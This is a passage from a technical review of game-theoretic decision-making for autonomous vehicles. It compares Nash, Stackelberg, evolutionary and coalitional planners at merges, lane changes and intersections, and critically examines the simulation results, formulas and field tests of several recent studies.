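In the faster traffic, the Nash planner had 10 collisions and the Stackelberg leader had 22, with almost the same merging time. The difference is probably real, but it can't be attributed to selecting the equilibrium with the lowest social cost, because no Nash planner with another selection rule was tested. The other cars also didn't choose their actions by solving the game. They assumed that the merging car would keep its speed and reacted only once it came close, so the selected equilibrium was at most a prediction of their behavior.

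The planner improves this forecast with its beliefs about the other drivers. It multiplies the group's cost for each action by the probability that the group will *not* take it. Suppose asserting costs the group 10 and yielding 14, and the planner puts the chance of yielding at 70%. The adjusted costs are 7 for asserting and 4.2 for yielding, so the planner expects the group to yield. This adjustment makes sense among human drivers, who don't add up everybody's costs before deciding, but two AVs with different beliefs could choose different equilibria.

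Engle and colleagues' planner searches a graph of possible movements for the Nash equilibrium that minimises any overall cost the designer specifies. At a four-way intersection, that cost was $\alpha J_1 + (1-\alpha) J_2$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the costs to car 1 and car 2, and $\alpha$ is the weight on car 1's cost. Car 1 crossed first if $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, and car 2 did otherwise. If each car planned with slightly more weight on its own cost, both would therefore go. Engle and colleagues acknowledge that a chosen equilibrium may favour some cars and give the others an incentive to defect, and suggest that an outside authority could set the overall cost, for example to settle right of way.

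*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) treats the Nash equilibria as the set of acceptable joint manoeuvres and gives the vehicles a decentralised way to agree on one. The test case, two vehicles in a confined space, is modelled on deadlocks between AVs reported in the news. The method still assumes that each vehicle knows the other's intended destination.

### A bound for one chosen equilibrium

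The later bound of Hu, Wang and colleagues, twice the optimum when interactions are symmetric, applies to the equilibrium that a planner finds by minimising the potential. If no cost is negative and each pair of cars shares its collision cost equally, the potential $\Phi$ is never more than the social cost $C$ and never less than half of it. For the path $\gamma^\Phi$ that minimises the potential and the social optimum $\gamma^*$, this gives

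$$C(\gamma^\Phi) \le 2\,\Phi(\gamma^\Phi) \le 2\,\Phi(\gamma^*) \le 2\,C(\gamma^*)$$

The proof doesn't require cars to incur a cost on an empty road, so it also covers proximity costs that are zero at a distance. At the crossing where the cost of giving way is 1 for A and 90 for B, minimising the potential selects the equilibrium in which A gives way, which is the optimum. The bound doesn't apply to the other equilibrium, in which B gives way and the total cost is 90. The bound of 2 also holds when the equilibrium with the lowest social cost is chosen, provided the game meets the same conditions, because that equilibrium can't be worse than the one with the lowest potential.

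The guarantee weakens when a crash harms the two vehicles unequally. For the car and lorry with crash penalties of 90 and 10, the bound for the rescaled potential is 10 instead of 2. For this reason, Hu, Wang and colleagues suggest that designers avoid very unequal interaction weights.

Their vehicles are also somewhat more realistic than those in Zanardi and colleagues' theorem, because each follows a policy that corrects for disturbances to its own motion. The policy still doesn't respond to the other vehicles' actual positions.

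## A simulated comparison with an evolutionary game

The bounds on the price of anarchy limit how much cars can lose once they settle on a Nash equilibrium. Tian and Lin (2025), in *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, argue that AVs should use an evolutionary game instead of a Nash or Stackelberg game. In their view, a Stackelberg planner adapts poorly because it relies on predicting the driving styles of the cars around it. A Nash planner, they add, puts each car's own interest first, so nothing guarantees a good result for the group, and cars in a competitive merge may become so cautious that they cause congestion. They compared the evolutionary game with both in simulation.

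### Strategies that spread

Biologists developed evolutionary game theory in the 1970s to explain how animals settle conflicts. In its models, a large population plays the same game repeatedly, and strategies that do better than average become more common without any player having to calculate an equilibrium.

The unmarked crossing can serve as an example. Suppose that many A cars and many B cars meet there day after day, and let $p$ be the share of A cars that go and $q$ the share of B cars that go. For an A car, going costs $100q$ on average and yielding costs $5-2q$, so going saves $5-102q$. For a B car it saves $9-101p$. The replicator equations let each share grow in proportion to that saving:

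$$\dot p = p(1-p)(5-102q), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(9-101p)$$

If half of each group goes at first, crashes are so frequent that the share of cars that go falls in both groups, slightly faster in A. Once the share in A drops below 9/101, going becomes the better choice for B cars again, and eventually every A yields and every B goes, which is the social optimum. If 90% of the A cars and 10% of the B cars go at first, the process ends in the other equilibrium, where A goes, B yields and the total cost is 8 instead of 3.

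Both end points are Nash equilibria, as is every stable resting point of the replicator equations. In this standard form, an evolutionary game mostly selects among Nash equilibria. The selection depends on where the population started and doesn't favour the outcome that is best for everybody.

*Modeling of lane-changing behaviors of human-machine co-driving vehicles* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the replicator equations to lane changes. One car changes lane or stays, and the car behind it in the target lane gives way or doesn't. The payoffs for both depend on safety, efficiency and comfort, along with fatigue for human drivers and energy savings for AVs. The combination that causes conflicts, in which one car changes lane and the other doesn't give way, appears only temporarily and is never a stable end point.

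That is less reassuring than it sounds, because "temporarily" refers to the time a population takes to adapt over many encounters. Two particular cars meet once, for a few seconds, and one refusal at the wrong moment is enough to cause a crash. A fleet whose software learns from every trip might adapt this way, but it would have to get through the temporary phase on real roads or in a simulator.

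### Imitation and mutation among four cars

In Tian and Lin's simulation, evolution happens within a single drive. Four cars adjust their speeds at every time step of a ten-second run, either by imitation or by what Tian and Lin call mutation. They tested a plain version, EGT, and a second version, CEGT, whose "causal" module sets how often a car imitates or mutates.

In the text, a car that imitates finds the neighbour with the highest reward and takes a speed close to that neighbour's, plus a small random amount. The printed formula instead adds the random amount to the car's own speed. The printed algorithm then discards the result, because it sets the car's final speed to the best speed stored so far, which is still the current speed at that point. A car that followed the algorithm exactly would keep its current speed instead of imitating a neighbour. Imitation would also require each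 car to know its neighbours' rewards, which it can't see from outside, so the method is less decentralised than Tian and Lin suggest.

A car that mutates computes the reward for 41 speeds, from 2 metres per second below its present speed to 2 above in steps of 0.1, and keeps the best. This is a systematic search for the car's own best response to where the other cars are, looking one step ahead, whereas a mutation in biology is random. Nash planners that work by repeated best responses do much the same thing over a longer horizon.

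The reward for car $i$ has four parts:

$$r_i = \frac{S}{\max(d,1)} + E\,\frac{v_i}{\bar v} - (N-1)\,\gamma\lambda\,u + A$$

Here $d$ is the distance between consecutive cars, $v_i$ is the car's speed, $\bar v$ is the average speed of all $N$ cars, and $S$, $E$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The number $u$ is a random draw between the lowest and highest number of collisions in any earlier step, and $A$ is the causal adjustment.

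The first part is meant to reward safety, but it does so only if $S$ is negative. Tian and Lin call $S$ a "constant baseline reward" without giving its value or sign. With $S = -100$, the reward is $-10$ at a gap of 10 metres and $-5$ at 20 metres, whereas $S = 100$ would give the closer car the higher reward.

The second part, for efficiency, compares a car's speed with the average. The four cars' efficiency rewards therefore always add up to $4E$, however fast they drive. A car can increase its efficiency reward only by driving faster than the others, at their expense, which is an odd incentive in a framework for cooperation.

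The third part, called the cooperation reward, contains nothing about the other cars' speed, delay or comfort. If the computer draws $u$ once per step, the term adds the same amount to all 41 options and can't affect the choice. If it draws a new $u$ for each option, the term makes the choice partly random. The causal adjustment $A$ is also the same for all 41 speeds, so it doesn't affect the choice. Only the car's own gap and relative speed guide the search, so a mutating car is self-interested in the sense used throughout.

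### The causal module

The adjustment $A$ matters elsewhere, in the choice between imitation and mutation:

$$P_{\text{imitation}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-\alpha)}}, \qquad A = m z + \bar C$$

where $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, $m$ sets the amount of randomness, $\bar C$ is the cars' average "causal influence" in the previous step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shape the curve. In an example, the influences vary between −0.1 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and no noise, that range moves the probability of imitation only between 47.5% and 52.5%. With $m = 1$, the noise would typically be about ten times as large as the influence. Tian and Lin don't give the values they used, so the module may have had a strong effect or hardly any.

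A car's causal influence is a constant times the correlation between its past positions and its rewards. As printed, this correlation is undefined because the list of rewards repeats the current reward once for every earlier step. The covariance and the standard deviation of the rewards are therefore both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. The published graphs show influences that rise and fall, so the code must compute something else.

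The most likely candidate is the correlation with the real history of rewards, but even that would have little to do with causes. A car on a motorway only moves forward, so its position rises steadily with time, and a correlation with position is nearly a correlation with time. A positive influence would therefore mean that the car's reward had been rising. Tian and Lin take it as a sign that the car's actions are cooperative and reduce the risk of collisions, but a car whose reward rose because it had pulled ahead of the others would also have a positive influence.

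### Results on one lane and two

In the first scene, four cars follow one another in a single lane. In the second, there are two lanes and one car intends to change lanes. All cars start at a random speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, with 10 to 20 metres between them. The evolutionary game sets only the cars' speeds, and lane changes follow a separate rule. In the published algorithm, a car has a 10% chance at each step of checking whether it can change lanes, and it does so if the other lane has enough room. It then crosses along a smooth curve, a fifth-degree polynomial that begins and ends without sideways speed or acceleration.

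The collision counts below are averages over 100 random starts. The speeds are rough ranges for cars 2 to 4 over 10 starts, and the two-lane speeds come from runs with collision penalties of −100 and −200.

| Planner | Collisions, one lane | Collisions, two lanes | Speed, one lane (m/s) | Speed, two lanes (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT | 1.5 | 0.4 | 10–15 | 10–15 |
| EGT | 2.8 | 2.5 | not given | not given |
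| Nash | 4.5 | 3 | below 5 | often below 5 |
| Stackelberg | 3.6 | 0.7 | 5–10 | below 10 |

CEGT has the fewest collisions and the highest speeds in both scenes. Stackelberg does better than Nash in both scenes, as it did for the ego car in Hang and colleagues' lane-change test.

Car 1 is an exception on two lanes, where it mostly drives more slowly under CEGT than under the other two planners. Tian and Lin call this a sacrifice that lets the other cars go faster. Car 1 starts in front in the single-lane scene. If the numbering is the same in both scenes, their explanation is hard to follow, because a slow car in front normally holds up the cars behind it. Driving slowly might help a car that wants to change lanes in front of Car 1, but the published results don't report that case separately.

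### What counts as a collision

The simulation registers a collision whenever two cars are less than a lane's width apart sideways and closer than a "safe distance" lengthwise, so the collision counts aren't counts of crashes. Tian and Lin don't state the safe distance. If it is 10 metres, a pair could be in "collision" the moment a run begins, but if it is 5 metres, the cars are touching or nearly so.

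The run also continues after a collision is counted, so the same pair can apparently be counted again at every step. This would explain how single runs with four cars on one lane reached 16 and 18 collisions. With ten steps a second, a pair that stayed slightly too close for half a second would count as five collisions. An average of 4.5 may therefore reflect one long close approach, and a planner that lets cars queue closely at walking pace would look more dangerous than one that has a brief crash at full speed.

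The Nash cars' low speeds make this a serious possibility. Tian and Lin ran the two-lane scene with collision penalties of −100, −200 and −300. The Nash cars were already slow at −100. At −300, car 1 slowed to 2 or 3 metres per second and the other Nash cars almost stopped. The CEGT cars stayed at 10 to 15, except car 1, which drove at 8 to 12. Under Stackelberg, car 1 kept to 10 to 12 and the others drove at speeds between those of the Nash and CEGT cars.

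It is strange for a Nash equilibrium to bring all four cars nearly to a halt. The car in front has a clear road, and by speeding up it would gain time and open the gap behind it. As long as its cost function gives any weight to speed, standing still isn't its best response. The simulation's collision handling may explain the result. The published algorithm slows both cars whenever two are too close. If the Nash simulation used the same rule, a pair that got too close would slow down, still be too close at the next step and slow down again. The standstill would then come from the simulator rather than from Nash play.

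A simpler explanation for the CEGT cars' steady speeds is that they choose a speed without counting the collision penalty. The algorithm adds the penalty to a car's reward after a collision but leaves it out of the reward that a mutating car computes for each speed, so tripling it should make little difference. Tian and Lin present the steady speeds as evidence that the method works under different settings. They give no collision counts for the three penalties, so it is also unclear whether any planner became safer as the penalty rose.

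### Negative times to collision

In the single example runs, the CEGT cars' time-to-collision stays above 8 seconds, twice the 4-second threshold that Tian and Lin chose. Averaged over ten one-lane runs, time-to-collision stays above the threshold for CEGT, but for Nash and Stackelberg it falls as low as −300 seconds about 2 seconds into the run. Tian and Lin describe this as a high risk of collisions.

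A negative average doesn't measure danger. According to the same passage, time-to-collision is negative when the car behind is slower than the car in front, which means the gap is growing. A car 15 metres behind another and slower by 5 millimetres per second has a value of −3,000 seconds. That value alone contributes −300 to an average of ten, although the two cars are a safe distance apart and driving at almost the same speed. The paper's definition rules such values out, because it sets time-to-collision to infinity when the car behind is not the faster one. A negative value can then occur only if the faster car behind has already run into the one in front.

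The average for CEGT is not much more informative, because a mean above 4 seconds can include runs in which two cars came within half a second of each other. The lowest value in each run would have shown whether this happened.

### Rewards and opponents

On one lane, CEGT earned a total reward of about 93,359 in the comparison with EGT, which earned 57,848. In the comparison with Nash and Stackelberg, which used the same scene and also covered ten starts, CEGT earned 162,388. The difference between CEGT's two totals is almost twice its lead over EGT.

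In that second comparison, Nash received a reward of 49,545 and Stackelberg −176,039, even though the Stackelberg cars on one lane had fewer collisions and drove faster. The reward evidently doesn't track collisions or speed, the two things it is supposed to combine. CEGT's search also presumably optimizes this same reward, which gives CEGT an advantage on this measure.

The largest gap in the comparison is that Tian and Lin don't state the cost functions of their Nash and Stackelberg planners, how far ahead they plan, or which car leads. A Stackelberg planner with a badly chosen leader can do almost arbitrarily badly, as the tests of role conflict showed. Braking limits also matter, because a CEGT car may change its speed by 2 metres per second in one step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, that is about twice the braking that tyres allow on a dry road. Nash and Stackelberg cars with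 ordinary brakes would have had the harder task, since a car that starts 10 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has to brake at 5 metres per second squared from the first moment.

Results from the two-lane scene also contradict the explanation for CEGT's success. The paper lists as a contribution that the evolutionary game improves performance by removing the leader-follower relationship. Plain EGT has no leader or follower, yet it had 2.5 collisions per run, compared with 0.7 for Stackelberg. Only the version with the extra module had fewer collisions than Stackelberg, by 0.3 per run.

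Tian and Lin also did not compute the plan that would be best for all four cars together. They can show that CEGT's cars drive faster than the Nash cars, but without that plan they can't show how much of the possible benefit of cooperation the Nash cars missed or CEGT recovered.

The comparison between CEGT and EGT is the most credible, because the two versions share a design and presumably a reward function. CEGT cut the collision count by 46% on one lane and by 84% on two. If the code follows the recent trend in rewards, the module makes a car tend to keep its speed while rewards are rising and search for a new one when they fall. This sensible rule may well produce fewer close approaches than switching at a fixed or random rate. Other studies better support the criticisms of the two older models. For example, Deng and colleagues found more collisions when a planner ignored the follower's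 style. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the CEGT study.

### A merge against named opponents

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests an evolutionary planner against three published planners. The AV approaches on a ramp beside five cars travelling at 10 metres per second and interacts with them one at a time. In each interaction, the AV can yield or merge, and the other driver can yield or accelerate. The planner builds the payoff table, solves the replicator equations and acts according to the stable point.

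The AV also tests how other drivers react. In one run it sped up after about 2 seconds, and the driver of the third car accelerated half a second later to keep it out. The planner had started by assuming a driving style in the middle of the possible range, and it narrowed the range each time a driver reacted contrary to its prediction. It rated this driver as aggressive, and the AV merged ahead of the more conservative driver behind. When all five drivers were aggressive, the AV kept slowing down and merged late.

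The opponents are the Nash planner of Zhang, Han and Grammatico, the Stackelberg planner with aggressiveness estimation, and the potential game of Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues. Each planner ran 100 tests:

| Measure | Nash | Stackelberg | Potential game | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Mean time-to-collision (s) | 4.51 | 5.85 | 5.45 | 6.22 |
| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
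| Final speed of the fifth car (m/s) | 8.75 | 8.41 | 7.88 | 9.12 |

Nash play, the worst performer in the simulations of Tian and Lin, had no collisions here. The two evolutionary methods have little in common beyond the name, and neither do the two Nash planners, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. But the result does suggest that the poor figures for Nash came from one particular version of it. (The three older planners' collision rates are the same as those Zhang, Han and Grammatico reported for their 100 replayed merges. With such small numbers, this may be chance.)

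The evolutionary planner has a modest advantage, mainly in comfort and traffic flow. The probing and the different payoffs are the more likely reasons. The replicator equations probably aren't the cause, because their stable points are Nash equilibria of the same payoff table.

### Payoffs from recorded lane changes

In all these games, the designers chose the payoffs. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, instead estimated them from 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo Open Motion recordings. They sorted the cars into two groups by how they moved. Lane changers in the "cooperative" group took longer and gained no speed, and cooperative cars behind them slowed down to make room. By this measure, 69% of the Waymo cars and 58% of the human drivers changed lanes cooperatively. Among the cars behind, 33% of the Waymo cars and 26% of the human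 drivers made room. They then fitted payoffs that would make the observed choices likely, allowing for drivers who don't always pick the better option.

They were looking for social dilemmas, situations in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other or afraid of being exploited. About 4% of the lane changes were a dilemma for the car changing lane, and 11% for the car behind. Going by their tables, only 33 of the 7,636 lane changes were a dilemma for both cars, and only one was a prisoner's dilemma for both, like the example in which neither car slows down.

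To see whether cooperation would spread, Chung and colleagues placed 400 simulated vehicles on a grid. At each step the vehicles played one of the recorded situations with their neighbours. Each then compared its average payoff $E_X$ with that of a random neighbour of its own kind, human or automated, and copied the neighbour's strategy with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(E_Y-E_X)/K}}$$

Vehicles imitate their neighbours, as is usual in evolutionary game theory. With a noise level $K$ of 2, a vehicle has a 73% chance of copying a neighbour who is 2 units better off. About half the AVs and 42% of the human drivers cooperated at first. Cooperation grew whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic, and every run with the largest neighbourhoods ended with all vehicles cooperating.

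This supports the idea that repeated play can favour cooperation, but the payoffs depend on labels that may be wrong. A car behind that slows by 5 metres per second, the average for those labelled cooperative, may be making room or approaching a red light. The recordings contain no lane changes between two AVs, so Chung and colleagues assumed that AVs treat each other as they treat human drivers. They present the work as a method rather than as findings about traffic, because of inaccuracies in the dataset. Mutual dilemmas were also so rare that the simulation provides little evidence about whether imitation can overcome one.

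### Adaptation measured against the optimum

Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, do have the yardstick that the CEGT study lacks. A weaving ramp is a short stretch of motorway where cars coming on have to cross the paths of cars going off. Cars passing through in the lane next to the ramps can stay there or bypass the conflict by moving over. Each of 1,000 simulated vehicles stays with a probability $\pi_i$ and adjusts it after every step:

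$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i + \eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,(J_i^{\text{bypass}} - J_i^{\text{stay}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Human drivers count only their own delay. AVs weigh it against the delay their choice causes to everybody, using the same angle as social value orientation.

With human drivers only, learning from experience brings the cars to within 1 to 2% of the calculated selfish equilibrium and keeps them there. In the cases studied, too few cars stay in their lane at this equilibrium, and the total delay is higher than it could be.

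Adding AVs that account for total delay doesn't reduce that delay at first. Suppose 40% of the cars stay when everybody is selfish. If 30% of the cars are altruistic AVs that always stay, the lane becomes less attractive to human drivers, and more of them move over until the total is back at 40%. The delay starts to fall only when the AVs' share exceeds the selfish equilibrium's share of staying cars. It then falls steadily until it levels off, and if the AVs are fully altruistic, it levels off at the social optimum.

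The simulation reproduces these three phases, but the convergence proof doesn't quite cover them. The proof assumes that all vehicles have similar probabilities of staying, whereas in the first phase the altruists always stay and the human drivers compensate by staying less often. Under the proof's simplified equations, even the first few altruistic AVs would reduce the delay.

A larger share of AVs also helped traffic recover after a sudden change in demand. The vehicles settled within a few steps when at least 70% were AVs, but took 30 to 40 steps when 40 to 50% were. Delays were shared least evenly when all the AVs were fully altruistic, because the waiting fell on the cars that stayed, but the inequality was small in every case.

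## A cooperative game tested in mixed traffic

At the weaving ramp, each altruistic AV independently considered the total delay. Cars that exchange data can plan as a group with one objective. Game theorists call such a group a coalition, or the grand coalition if it includes all the players. The researchers who compared Nash and Stackelberg lane changes in 2020 later built coalitional games for connected AVs, which share their positions and plans by radio. A later method, the adaptive potential game, adds human drivers who have not agreed to cooperate.

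### Coalitions of connected cars

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone*, simulated a car merging from a ramp beside two cars on the main road. Each car has a cost for safety, comfort and efficiency, with the same style weights as in the 2020 lane-change planner. The cars either minimise their own costs separately or form a grand coalition that minimises the sum:

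| Car | All normal, separate | All normal, coalition | Merging car aggressive, separate | Merging car aggressive, coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| Car in the next lane | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
| Car in the far lane | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
| Sum | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

The coalition lowers the total cost by only about 1% in both scenes. When all three cars drive normally, each gains a little. When the merging car is aggressive, it has to slow down for the others, and its cost rises by 1.9%. Under the paper's rule of individual rationality, a car stays in a coalition only if its share of the cost is no higher than its cost outside the coalition, so the aggressive car leaves.

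The other two cars save 3,479 between them, so they could compensate the merging car for the 1,376 it loses and still be 2,103 better off. The paper's definition allows this kind of sharing, but the test compares each car's own cost without any transfers.

In a second test, five normal cars all joined the coalition, and the car in the next lane slowed down and moved over to make room for the merging cars. When the two cars in the far lane were aggressive, they left the coalition and blocked the car in the next lane from moving over, so it could only slow down.

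The gains in speed are larger at junctions. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at An Unsignalized Roundabout*, compared the grand coalition with a Stackelberg game among five cars. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, compared it with four cars that each minimised their own cost. Both scenes include one aggressive car:

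| Scene | All cars, non-cooperative (m/s) | All cars, coalition (m/s) | Aggressive car, non-cooperative (m/s) | Aggressive car, coalition (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 7.59 | 7.88 | 8.10 | 7.85 |
| Intersection | 4.83 | 5.23 | 6.29 | 6.07 |

Overall speed rises by 4% at the roundabout and 8% at the intersection. Every car gets faster except the aggressive one, which loses 3% at each. (The printed weights for the roundabout give the aggressive car the least interest in speed, so two labels in that table are probably swapped.)

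The effect on safety at the intersection is mixed. The smallest gap between any two cars fell from 4.21 to 3.72 metres, while the lowest time-to-collision rose from 1.52 to 2.01 seconds. The intersection study also tried a "fuzzy" coalition, in which each car joins to a degree that depends on its driving style. The overall speed was then 4.96 metres per second and the aggressive car's speed was 6.14, both between the two extremes.

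These results come from one simulated run per method, so they illustrate how a coalition redistributes speed but don't establish an average gain. Every car was also connected and followed the plan.

### The Shapley value

A coalition needs a way to decide how much each member matters. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a participant's average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. For a group $N$ in which each subgroup $n$ can achieve a value $S(n)$, participant $i$ gets

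$$\varphi_i = \sum_{n \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|n|!\,(|N|-|n|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[S(n \cup \{i\}) - S(n)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the subgroup $n$, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly that subgroup joins before $i$.

Suppose that car 1 achieves a value of 6 alone, car 2 achieves 2 alone, and together they achieve 12. There are two possible orders:

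| Order of joining | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, then car 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Car 2, then car 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 4 |

The two values add up to 12, the total the cars achieve together. Each car gets what it achieves alone plus half of the 4 they gain by cooperating.

### One potential for individual and shared goals

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, use the Shapley value to decide whose interests count more at an intersection without signals. They start from the individual vehicle, whose utility (a quantity to make large) is

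$$u_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big( r_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij}(a_i, a_j) \Big)$$

Each vehicle's own reward $r_i$ covers progress towards its destination and a smooth ride. The shared reward $r_{ij}$ is the difference between two vehicles' arrival times at the point where their paths cross. If one vehicle is 20 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second and the other is 30 metres away travelling at 6 metres per second, they arrive after 2 and 5 seconds, and the reward is 3. The discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 makes later steps count less.

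The system's utility adds up all the own rewards and counts each pair's shared reward once:

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \sum_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} r_{ij} \Big)$$

$S$ is a potential function, so the joint plan with the highest $S$ is a Nash equilibrium. Fang and colleagues describe this as optimising individual and system goals at the same time, but the plan can fall short of the social optimum, as in other potential games that count each shared reward once instead of twice. The cooperation comes from the weights and from the connected AVs carrying out one joint plan. The potential alone doesn't make a planner cooperative, since Kataria and colleagues use a function of the same form for a plain Nash controller.

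### Weights that adapt

With the weights included, the system's utility at each step becomes

$$\sum_i \varphi_i\,\alpha_i\, r_i + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\varphi_i+\varphi_j}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta_i+\beta_j}{2}\; r_{ij}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe a driver's style. A high $\alpha_i$ means that the driver cares mostly about their own progress, and a high $\beta_i$ means that they are sensitive to conflicts. The planner predicts what each human driver will do, compares the prediction with what the driver does, and corrects the two weights ten times a second. (The printed rule for this can't work, because the driver's observed behaviour drops out when one takes the derivative. The code presumably reduces the squared difference between the predicted and observed rewards.)

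The Shapley value $\varphi_i$ gives more influence to vehicles that matter more to the system at that moment, and it falls to zero as a vehicle leaves the area. Fang and colleagues expect it to be highest for vehicles inside the intersection, where the danger is greatest. However, the printed reward suggests the opposite, because it is smallest for two vehicles about to arrive at the same time.

The two-car example shows what the Shapley weights do. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 2/3 for car 1 and 1/3 for car 2. Suppose that slowing down costs either car 4 in its own reward and adds 3 to the shared reward, and that all the style weights are 1:

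| Car that slows down | Change in its own utility | Change in $S$ without weights | Change in $S$ with Shapley weights | Change in the sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.17 | +2 |
| Car 2 | −1 | −1 | +0.17 | +2 |

Without weights, neither car slows down, although the pair would gain 2 if one did. In this case, the Shapley weights give car 2's own reward little weight, so the plan has car 2 slow down and the pair gains 2.

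But car 2 loses 1 by complying, so the plan is no longer an equilibrium. Fang and colleagues say that the Shapley weights turn the game into a weighted potential game, in which a vehicle's utility still changes in proportion to $S$. That holds only if the vehicles in each pair have equal weights, and the method is designed to use unequal ones. Averaging unequal weights causes the same problem as the average crash penalty did for the car and the lorry. The guarantee that no vehicle can gain by deviating applies to the unweighted game.

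The use of the Shapley value is also unusual. It normally divides a payoff, and the argument that it is fair depends on that. Using it to decide whose time is worth more may be sensible traffic management, but the fairness argument no longer applies.

### Simulations by share of connected cars

In the main simulations, eight vehicles approach an intersection from 30 to 50 metres away at 6 to 10 metres per second. Between three and eight of them are connected AVs. The rest are simulated human drivers who play a non-cooperative game, with preferences fitted to recordings from an intersection in Shanghai. In a replay test, these simulated drivers passed in the same order as the real ones in 92% of cases. A run succeeds if nobody collides and all vehicles clear the intersection within 40 seconds. Fang and colleagues ran 100 trials for each share of connected AVs:

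| What adapts | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed weights) | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Driver styles only | 89% | 90% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Shapley values only | 90% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Both | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Fang, Hang and Sun's project page for *Towards Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* lists gains of 7.5 percentage points on average, 14 at most and 3 when all vehicles cooperate. These are gains from using adaptive rather than fixed weights in the same potential game, so they don't measure how the method compares with Nash or Stackelberg play.

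The 14-point gain with three connected AVs is probably real, since failures fell from 21 to 7. The 3-point gain with eight could easily be chance. When all vehicles are connected, the planner has no human drivers' style to estimate, so the last two rows of the table describe the same planner, but they differ by 2 points.

Fang and colleagues also compared the full method with six others. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision:

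| Method | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive potential game | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coalitional game | 9 | 11 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Car-following rule with projected vehicles | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Search for a passing order | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Temporal safety constraints | 21 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
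| Multi-agent path finding | 23 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

None of the six is a Nash or Stackelberg planner, so the study has no direct comparison with either. The coalitional game is the merging method of Hang, Lv and colleagues. It had no collisions when all the cars were connected, but among human drivers it had one in up to 18% of runs. Fang and colleagues attribute these collisions to its assumption that everyone will cooperate.

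The adaptive game's few remaining failures were mostly timeouts. With three connected AVs, 6 runs ran out of time and 1 ended in a collision. The game's average delay was 7.6 seconds when all vehicles were connected. Its average delay was the shortest of any method at most shares of connected vehicles, but when few cars were connected, path finding and the temporal constraints were slightly faster and much less safe. In 1.4% of the game's encounters, the second vehicle followed the first through the shared area within a second, about the same rate as for the car-following rule.

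The simulated drivers suit the method rather well. They choose actions by weighing efficiency, comfort and safety, and their three types differ mainly in the weight on safety. The estimator adjusts one weight on progress and another on conflicts, which roughly matches how these drivers decide. A distracted driver, or one who has misread the right of way, would be a harder test.

### The field test

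Fang and colleagues then tried the method with real cars at Tongji Small Town, a test site. Their system places real and virtual vehicles in one digital scene, so a real AV can brake for a car that exists only in software. The tests involved five to twelve vehicles at intersections and roundabouts. Two or three of the vehicles were real connected AVs with safety drivers on board.

For comparison, they first ran two AVs on the software of an unnamed self-driving startup, with one human driver in a third vehicle. All three vehicles accelerated towards the intersection for about 8 seconds, then braked hard and stopped. The human driver left first. The two AVs remained stopped until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

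The run with the adaptive game added three virtual human-driven cars. A device showed the human driver the planner's recommended speed, which they were free to ignore. At first, the plan let one of the AVs go early. A virtual car that was supposed to wait kept accelerating, so the planner reclassified it as aggressive and slowed the AV until the car had passed. The human driver considered speeding up after 2 seconds, but saw several cars approaching fast and followed the recommendation instead. All the vehicles crossed.

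This shows that the planner runs in real time on real cars and can revise its plan when a vehicle doesn't follow it. We can't tell how much better the planner is than the startup's software, because Fang and colleagues describe one run of each, the traffic differed, and the human driver received advice only in the second run. They also ran a test at a roundabout but published only a video of it. Nobody from outside the experiment drove any of the real cars.

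### What cooperation requires

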